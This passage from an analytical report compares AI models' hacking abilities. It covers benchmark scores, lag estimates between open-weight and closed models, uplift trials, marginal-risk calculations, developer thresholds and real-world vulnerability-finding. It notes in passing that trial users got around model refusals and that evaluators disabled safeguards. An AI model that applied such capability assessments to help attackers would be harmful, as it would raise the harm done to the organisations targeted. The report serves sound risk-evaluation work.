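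AISI estimated the gap by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. This held at all four levels of difficulty. Over ten runs of The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 months for most of 2025.

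The precision of the estimate is limited by the time between closed-model releases, because a model that falls between two releases has to be matched to one of them. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it hadn't tuned its set-up for them. It repeated the comparison on its full suite with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

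Readers can infer little about the gap in ability from a gap in months unless they know how fast the frontier is moving. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the lagging models can. If the frontier sped up while the lag stayed the same, the difference in ability would grow.

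CAISI estimates lags in a different way, using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model a single ability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fits these values at once to a large table of results. The models don't all need to have attempted the same tasks, because other models' results show how hard each task is. On the scale in CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it solves it about 9% of the time.

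By this method, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which agrees with AISI's estimate of a four-month lag. A lag in overall ability, which also includes mathematics, science and software engineering, is a poor substitute for a lag measured on hacking. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It put the overall lag of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about eight months, whereas AISI found a five-month lag on its short hacking tasks.

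### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the most capable US models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the US models' average score on ExploitBench.

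| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's ExploitBench score is more than 40% of the US average, but the model earned it on the earlier steps. It never managed to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws, and running code is the result that matters most to an attacker. These 41 failures are firmer evidence than ten failures on one network. If the flaws were independent and equally hard, the failures would put Kimi K3's true success rate at this step below about 7%.

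On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 1 of 10 attacks, while the best closed models had completed 6 and 7. Completion counts alone are weak evidence of a difference between these models, since comparing 1 with 6 gives a p-value of about 0.06. The average number of steps completed distinguishes them better because it includes progress made in failed runs. Still, no model had completed the range in March, and by August a model that anyone could download had done so.

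AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They estimated its place on CAISI's ability scale from ExploitBench alone, so they gave the estimate a wider confidence interval. This accounts for having fewer results, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually weak at exploits and better at other kinds of hacking.

On 8 December 2026, AISI reported on Moonshot's next model in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which was at the frontier in June, on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the numbers:

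| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The agent starts inside the network and has to complete a 23-step path. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. In the advanced version, the agent starts outside with no login details, and its only target is a deliberately vulnerable website. Both models used the same scaffold and tools without internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing, so refusals didn't distort the comparison.

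Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. The results support "comparable" only in a loose sense, and Faisal notes that they don't rule out modest differences. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro's true success rate could be anywhere from about 25 percentage points below Mythos 5's to over 40 points above it. The similar step averages make a very large difference less likely.

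To show that two models are equivalent, evaluators need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and collect enough results for the whole confidence interval to fall inside that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its limits in advance. It also checks the method by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. With a limit of ten percentage points, ten runs per model could never be enough to show equivalence.

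The tie on Zero Energy adds little evidence that the two models are equally capable, since both could be too weak for the range and still differ in ability. Their results do differ clearly from those of GPT-6.2 Astra. If two equally good models made 12 runs each and 12 of the 24 runs succeeded, the chance that one model would get all the successes is less than one in a million, so a small sample is enough to detect a difference that large.

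AISI didn't test Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to develop exploits, which had been Kimi K3's clearest weakness. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Comparing the model with Mythos 5 can't show how much difference the cut made, because that would require a version of the same model without it. AISI also ran the model through Moonshot's online service, so the result applies to the downloadable weights only if the service runs the same version.

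Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro were firmly shown to match the other model, it would not be acceptable under the Forum's second argument, because that argument requires similar safeguards on both models. Nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers.

### When the test creates or hides a difference

A small change in the set-up can shift a score by more than the gap between two models. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Using the prompt for GLM-5.2 but not for its rivals could have produced a false lead. The same evaluator can also get different results for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, both from July.

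CAISI's precautions in the GLM-5.2 assessment were fairly thorough. It ran the agents on the same basic scaffold, with a fixed limit for each benchmark, such as 300 messages per task on ExploitBench. It had the developers' external filters switched off for the US models, though these models could still refuse because of their training. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and checked that it could reproduce some of the scores Z.ai had published. A failure to do so would probably have meant a mistake in the installation.

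Using the same scaffold for every model can be unfair, because it may suit one model better than another. Evaluators can also report a second comparison in which each model uses the best scaffold they could find for it. This doesn't isolate the model as a shared scaffold does, but it is closer to what attackers would do.

Contamination can also skew a comparison in favour of one model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test that CAISI wrote. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the tests also measured different things, but it can't be the cause of a high score on a private test.

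Saturated tests give unequal models nearly equal scores. By CAISI's formula, if a model that is 400 points ahead of another solves a task 50% of the time, the weaker model solves it 9% of the time. If the task is so easy that the stronger model solves it 99.9% of the time, the weaker one solves it 99% of the time, a difference that hardly any test could detect. CAISI's results show the same pattern across subjects. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 21.4% and 57.2% on ExploitBench.

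When a test is too easy to separate models, evaluators usually turn to a harder one. Zero Energy, for example, separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models. But every model scores zero on a test that is too hard, so evaluators need tasks at many levels of difficulty, with most near the level where the models succeed only some of the time.

Adjusting for difficulty does not help when models are good at different things. In late 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored about the same on CVE-Bench, the test on vulnerable websites, with 65.6% and 66.7% respectively. On the CTF challenges of Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. In 2026, Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and slightly below it on CTF-Archive, although the CTF-Archive gap may be due to chance.

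The simple form of item response theory that CAISI uses can't represent two models that are each better at different tasks. It gives each model a single ability level, and the model with the higher level must have a better chance of success on every task. When CAISI combines benchmarks into one score, the ranking therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it includes and how many tasks each one has. The combined score is useful for following progress over years, when nearly all abilities rise together. For comparing two models released in the same month, the separate scores are more informative, and an evaluator worried about browser exploits should give more weight to ExploitBench than to any average.

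## From comparison to marginal risk

A new model can perform no better than an existing one and still add a lot of risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but anyone can download it and run it without safeguards. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an open model adds little risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. To estimate marginal risk, evaluators therefore have to compare a model with what attackers can already use, then work out how much more harm the model would let them do.

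### What a low score rules out

The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes two ways to draw conclusions about real attacks from CTF scores. One compares the new model with public models:

1. The new model solves fewer CTF challenges than a model that is already public.
2. CTF challenges need skills similar to those for finding flaws in real software, so the model that is worse at one is probably worse at the other.
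3. Attackers can already use the public model.
4. The new model therefore probably adds little.

The institute concludes only that the low score is "some evidence" that the new model is unlikely to be significantly more capable at finding real vulnerabilities. A conclusion about marginal risk also requires the third premise and the assumption that risk depends only on skill. A less skilled model could still add risk if it were much cheaper to run or refused fewer requests.

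The other argument compares the model with human experts:

1. The model fails CTF challenges that take experts a short time, such as half an hour.
2. Tasks that take experts longer are usually harder for models too.
3. The real attacks that evaluators worry about take experts weeks.
4. The model therefore probably can't carry them out.

Time horizons also depend on the second premise, which often doesn't hold for individual tasks, as with ARTEMIS in the university penetration test. A model may fail a half-hour challenge because it lacks one skill that a longer attack doesn't need. The institute recommends checking such assumptions with several independent experts.

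Both arguments start from a low score, and a high score doesn't support the opposite conclusions. Skill at CTFs is roughly a necessary condition for skill at real attacks, but it isn't a sufficient one. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into well-defended systems. They expect a model with that ability to pass a CTF test 95% of the time, and a model without it to pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 3%:

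(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.03

If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

The leading models now pass nearly all such tests, so neither argument gives reason to think they are safe. The comparison with public models still works for models behind the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter checks for open releases well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for any that overtake the closed models. It also warns that a comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm the model could do later.

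Even where the first argument works, it is less reassuring than it used to be. In 2024, a model weaker than the public ones was probably harmless. By April 2026, according to RAND, publicly available models had made complex hacking tasks feasible for anyone who could install Claude Code. A new model slightly weaker than those may add little risk, but it isn't harmless.

The second argument depends on tasks that the best models still fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, but its successors did not, and Irregular's seven Elite challenges are too few to show whether the argument holds for GPT-6 Astra. For models at this level, comparison can no longer show that the risk is negligible, so evaluators have to estimate how large it is.

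### From time saved to harm added

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with the harm that a type of attack already causes. For ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, evaluators would add up a year's ransoms, lost revenue and spending on defence. They would then estimate how much a model could increase that total.

Automation lets the same attackers make more attempts, because the model does time-consuming work such as adapting malware to each target. Attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, for instance because the attackers can now obtain zero-days or tailor emails to each victim. Accessibility increases the number of people who can carry out attacks, for instance if a model could reliably coach a beginner through every stage.

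The institute works through an example of automation. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours and an attacker works 2,000 hours a year, enough for 20 operations. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of the time, each operation takes 80 hours and the attacker can carry out 25:

1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

If harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks, the new risk is 1.25 times the baseline, and the model's marginal risk is the difference, 0.25 of the baseline. The same formula gives very different results as the automated share grows:

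| Share of time automated | Attacks in the same time | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as many | 0.25 of the baseline |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 times the baseline |
| 80% | 5 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 19 times |

Most of the increase comes at high levels of automation. Going from 20% to 50% automation allows 1.6 times as many attacks, while going from 80% to 95% allows four times as many. By this measure, a model that needs a person for a few hours per operation is therefore much less dangerous than one that needs a person for a few minutes. At 100% the formula divides by zero, because something other than the attacker's time, such as the price of computing or the supply of targets, then limits the number of attacks.

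The three effects multiply when they occur together. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The baseline is $50 million a year. A model then raises the number of attackers to 1,100, the attempts to 25 each and the success rate to 6%:

1,100 × 25 × 0.06 × $50,000 = $82.5 million

The model adds $32.5 million, or 65% of the baseline, although the separate increases of 10%, 25% and 20% add up to only 55%.

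Real effects are unlikely to be this regular, as the institute acknowledges. Attackers probably choose the easiest targets first, so the extra attacks may fail more often. If the five extra attacks in the first example succeed half as often as the original 20, the marginal risk falls from 0.25 to 0.125 of the baseline. But attacks that take less time also attract more attackers. If the number of attackers grows by 10% and all the attacks succeed as often as before, the marginal risk rises to about 0.38. The example also assumes that attackers spend all the time they save on more attacks. An attacker who spends five of the 20 saved hours checking the model's work can carry out only about 18% more attacks.

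The attacker may also be limited by something other than time. A gang that can launder only ten ransoms a year gains little from being able to collect 25. Defenders may use the same model to fix flaws faster, which would lower the success rate. Evaluators can often tell whether such effects raise or lower the estimate, even when they can't measure them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that estimates of marginal risk should give the absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Saying that a model raises risk by 25% likewise means little without the baseline. A 25% increase adds $12.5 million a year to the losses from a type of crime that costs $50 million annually, but $2.5 billion if that crime costs $10 billion.

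For rare disasters, the institute suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in the chance of the event. Several of the costliest attacks in history involved worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. If a worm would cause $10 billion of damage and a model raises its yearly chance from 1% to 1.5%, the model adds $50 million a year in expected damage. Evaluators can't determine from test scores whether the chance has risen by half a percentage point or by five, so they have to rely on experts and past cases.

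### Where AI makes attacks cheaper

The 20% in the institute's example is an assumption. To replace it with evidence, evaluators need to know which parts of an attack require a lot of time, money or skill, and how much a model helps with those parts. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argued that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce what those parts require. Discovering a zero-day, for example, can take experts months.

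The researchers tracked a "basket" of seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. They chose the attacks using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest, by studying records of real intrusions and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases.

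Bottlenecks matter because halving the cost of a step saves little if the step was already cheap. Suppose an attack requires $10,000 of skilled work, including $6,000 to build an exploit and $1,000 for reconnaissance. A model that halves the cost of reconnaissance makes the attack 5% cheaper, while one that halves the cost of the exploit makes it 30% cheaper. A benchmark that gives the two skills equal weight would not reflect this difference.

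Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges related to the bottlenecks, with up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, rather than giving them breakthrough abilities.

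These results are solve rates, but the framework requires costs. An attacker whose model solves 40% of evasion problems doesn't save 40% of the cost of evasion, because someone still has to notice which attempts failed and solve the other 60%. To account for this, Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "cost differential score" that would combine the time a model takes, its reliability, the expertise its user needs and how easily the model can repeat the work on other targets.

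The analysis also needs regular updating. In 2025, Gemini was weakest at exploiting vulnerabilities and strongest at evasion. In Irregular's tests in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better at network attack than at evasion. The challenges differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a defender who relied on the 2025 results could easily be guarding against the wrong stage of an attack.

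In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a second group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate financial damage from benchmark scores. They modeled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success, first with little or no use of AI and then with an AI that achieves given scores on Cybench and another benchmark, BountyBench. To find how uncertain the total damage was, they drew thousands of random values from the ranges their estimators considered plausible.

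In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm, and systems that could reliably solve both benchmarks raised it significantly further. No single factor explained most of the increase. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind of attack. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. Where both made estimates, the models often predicted less additional harm than the human experts. The human estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities.

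Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The structure of their estimates is still useful because it lets two experts who disagree about the total find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success. A harder problem is that the estimates stop rising once models saturate Cybench, even if further progress makes attacks much more damaging.

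### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials directly measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people. In 2024, Meta ran an early uplift study of its Llama 3 model. Sixty-two volunteers from its staff attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with both the internet and the model. Meta found no significant uplift for novices or experts. Everyone used the model second, after some practice, which should have made the model look more helpful than it was.

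AISI then commissioned a larger, randomized trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of connected tasks.

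Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with more technical experience. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, so it may have taught them the basics or motivated them to continue, without making them much better at the later steps.

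The lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the models didn't help. If about 80 of the participants were novices, half of them with AI, the 18-point difference would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The trial would have needed more than 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 18-point difference. An 18-point rise in the share of novices who can complete an attack would matter a great deal, but this trial could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

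Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures are harder to interpret than the completion rates, because the people who finish are not a random group. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed at least three more messages to get past them. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards on. An attacker using an open-weight model might avoid most of these delays.

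RAND published the trial on 28 May. On 25 June it published a test in which Claude Code succeeded on the same challenges, which made the trial's results out of date. The new test had no human comparison group, but almost nobody in the trial's control group had solved the harder challenges without AI, so that group still provides a useful baseline. If an agent can now solve the harder challenges from simple instructions, most of its success is uplift for any novice who can install and run it.

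Part of the change came from how people used the models. The trial's participants had to carry out the chatbots' advice themselves, whereas Claude Code ran the commands itself. As agents take over the work, a trial that compares people with and without AI produces nearly the same result as measuring the agent directly. Trials will remain more informative for attacks in which people still do something important, such as choosing victims or negotiating.

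An observational result differs from the trial's. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a competition run by Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking exercises, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams gained the most from AI, and less skilled teams did worse with it. The organisers don't seem to have assigned teams at random, so the teams that chose AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The competition is therefore weaker evidence of AI's effect than a trial, but it is a reason to test experts as well as beginners.

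### How developers word their thresholds

Some of the developers' capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, and others on what it adds. The Frontier Model Forum collected the wording that six of its members used in January 2026:

| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Ability or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond public research and tools, for a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Addition |
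| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | "Automating" is an ability; "enhancing" needs a baseline |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | Addition |
| Meta | An automated break-in to a well-protected company network, automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or widespread damage through large-scale fraud | Ability or outcome, with a test of addition elsewhere in its policy |
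| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift for people of low to medium skill in highly disruptive attacks. Critical: the same for low-skilled people exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new ways for experts to attack hardened targets | Mostly addition |
| OpenAI | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks. Critical: finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems, or planning and executing new attacks on hardened targets, without people | High: both. Critical: ability |

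The wording of a threshold can decide whether a model crosses it. Suppose a developer builds a model that can attack hardened systems without help, and an equally capable model is already free to download. The new model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold, because that threshold depends only on ability, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. The same model might not cross Amazon's threshold, because it gives attackers nothing beyond a tool they already have.

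Meta's policy considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, although its thresholds read like statements of ability alone. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that a model meets Meta's critical threshold only if the attack wouldn't happen without that particular model. A reader who saw only the table could easily misjudge what it takes to reach the threshold.

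Another problem with thresholds based on how much a model adds is that nobody has defined how much is enough. The Forum notes that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to use their own judgement. If RAND's 18-point difference for novices is real, one company could call it meaningful and another could ignore it without either breaking its policy.

Marginal risk also depends on who receives the help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, so developers may underestimate the risk by testing without expert users. Most thresholds that do specify a skill level focus on people with little skill. The Forum acknowledges that highly skilled, well-funded groups receive less attention, even though they may be able to do the most harm.

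A developer can also set its threshold by what a model can do, but choose its safeguards by how much risk the model adds. OpenAI's policy, as Williams and colleagues describe it, allows the company to relax its required safeguards if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had a similar clause in its May 2025 policy and said it would in that case press for US regulation. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' policies referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors.

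To use such a clause properly, a company has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, and companies often keep that information private. The company also has to be right that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues write that it might add more than expected, because some harms grow with the number of people who use an unprotected model and because attackers can combine models with different strengths. They add that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

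### When the baseline moves

Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, each of which makes cyberattacks 25% more harmful than they were with the model before. The developer's rule is not to release a model that raises the risk by more than 50%.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase since before the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% |
| 3 | 25% | 95% |
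| 4 | 25% | 144% |
| 5 | 25% | 205% |

Every release passes if the developer compares it with the previous one, yet by the end the risk has tripled:

1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05

If the baseline were the starting point, the second release would already have broken the rule. The same thing can happen between companies if each compares its new model with the best one its competitors have released.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these two reference points "post-AI" and "pre-AI" baselines, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. Developers measure against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models, so outsiders can't simply add up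 the reported increases.

One reply is to fix the reference date. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a static historical standard, which a developer sets once and keeps. A baseline of 2023 technology, for example, stays the same, so comparing against it shows the whole effect of AI since then. RAND's trial used such a baseline by giving its control group no AI. With a post-AI baseline, the control group would have had last year's model, and the trial would probably have found less uplift.

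A fixed date becomes harder to use as a baseline over time, because software, defences and attackers' methods all change for reasons unrelated to AI. After a few years, evaluators are comparing the present with a world they can no longer test. Comparing with a fixed date also doesn't show what a developer would achieve by withholding a model. If the first four releases in the example are open-weight models that anyone can keep using, cancelling the fifth still leaves the risk at 2.44 times its original level.

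Another reply is to use absolute thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, which require no earlier model for comparison. This reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. A "hardened" system in 2030 will probably have stronger defences than one in 2026, so a model could need more skill to cross the threshold even if its wording stays the same. This may be reasonable, since better defences reduce the danger.

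An absolute threshold on ability also does not set an absolute limit on harm. In comments on the first version of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued that developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk, but that limits on risk are better grounded in principle. They recommended using limits on risk mainly to set capability thresholds. Someone must still estimate how much harm a given ability would cause, but the developer can do this once, before the pressure of a release.

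Supporters of marginal risk can accept all this and still argue that marginal risk is the right measure for a decision about one model. People committed cybercrime long before language models existed, so the total amount of it doesn't show what a model contributed. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents little harm and deprives defenders of a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams and colleagues, who criticise comparison with competitors, consider marginal risk sensible in general, because catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances to estimate their absolute probability well. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI systems of all kinds, likewise concludes that absolute risk thresholds are rarely workable.

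This argument is strong when the alternative exists and the developer has no influence over it, but much weaker when the alternative is a model that a competitor is expected to release. Two companies may each be about to release a model that would double the harm from cyberattacks. Each can truthfully argue that withholding its own model would change little because the other's will soon be available. If both follow that reasoning, the harm doubles. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that there are only about three to ten frontier developers, so an equal share would be between a tenth and a third of the total risk. A company can't treat its share as negligible if the total is far above what anyone would accept.

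A developer deciding about one release needs to compare the model with what attackers can already get, taking into account the price and safeguards of those alternatives. Governments, and developers acting together, need to compare it with what was available at a fixed date, because they can affect the whole series of releases. Developers could publish both comparisons from the same tests at little extra cost by giving one control group no AI and another the best model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable, which is easier while they can still withdraw most of the models responsible.

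## What use outside the tests shows

Estimates of marginal risk depend on assumptions about what people will do with a model. Researchers can check those assumptions, and the tests themselves, by looking at how attackers and defenders already use models. If direct measurement shows that a model can break into company networks, its users should eventually break into some. If one model scores far above another, users of the higher-scoring model should get better results.

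### Frontier models and the UK government's own code

In spring 2026, the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier models to search the government's public code for unknown vulnerabilities. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the government's science and technology department. Its case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, covers a month of work across nine government organisations.

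The centre gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each project through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work, and then had a person check everything. Another ran conventional scanners first and had a model investigate what they flagged, including whether several weaknesses could combine into one attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for the model.

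The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The worst flaws could have let outsiders bypass a login, read private data or run their own code on government systems. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 excludes the time of the people who checked the findings, which probably cost much more. Departments already knew about some of the 407 and had protected against them. The centre didn't publish how many were new, how many false alarms the teams discarded, or what the conventional scanners would have found alone. The exercise is good evidence that models can find serious flaws in code that people depend on, but nobody can calculate recall or precision from it.

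According to the centre, synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real use because a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. In its own work, the agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and every confirmed flaw then joined a department's queue of repairs. Teams also had to choose which projects to search, and badly planned runs wasted tokens on unimportant ones. CyberGym doesn't measure any of this because it supplies the target and counts only the flaws that the agent triggers.

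The centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it, because many frontier and near-frontier models were about equally good at scanning code. Models differ widely on ExploitBench, but that benchmark tests exploiting vulnerabilities, while the hackathons were mostly about finding them.

### Mythos Preview and the surge in reported flaws

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found a similar split. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations early access, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could secure their software. Some security experts doubted the claim, and Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism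 Forum.

For exploitation, users' experience matched the test results. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In Anthropic's own work on real software, Mythos Preview often exploited a flaw to run its own code, which earlier models had rarely done. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies in the programme, reported that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack.

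The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The surge began when Mythos Preview came out, but spending on the search for flaws also rose greatly at that time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Separating the two causes would require giving an older model the same code and the same budget.

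Users' accounts don't settle the question either. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was referring to OpenAI's models too. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That is less impressive if the small models saw only the relevant piece of code, because most of the work in discovering a flaw is finding where to look.

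The weakest result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. Epoch AI inferred that earlier models had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. Another possible explanation is that curl had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found little.

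Epoch AI judged overall that the model's abilities were not just hype. It saw a clear improvement in exploitation but was uncertain whether discovery on a fixed budget had improved. It thought the main gains in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both would have helped the UK teams, whose people could not keep up with their agents. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 still needed people to direct the models and check their results.

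### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

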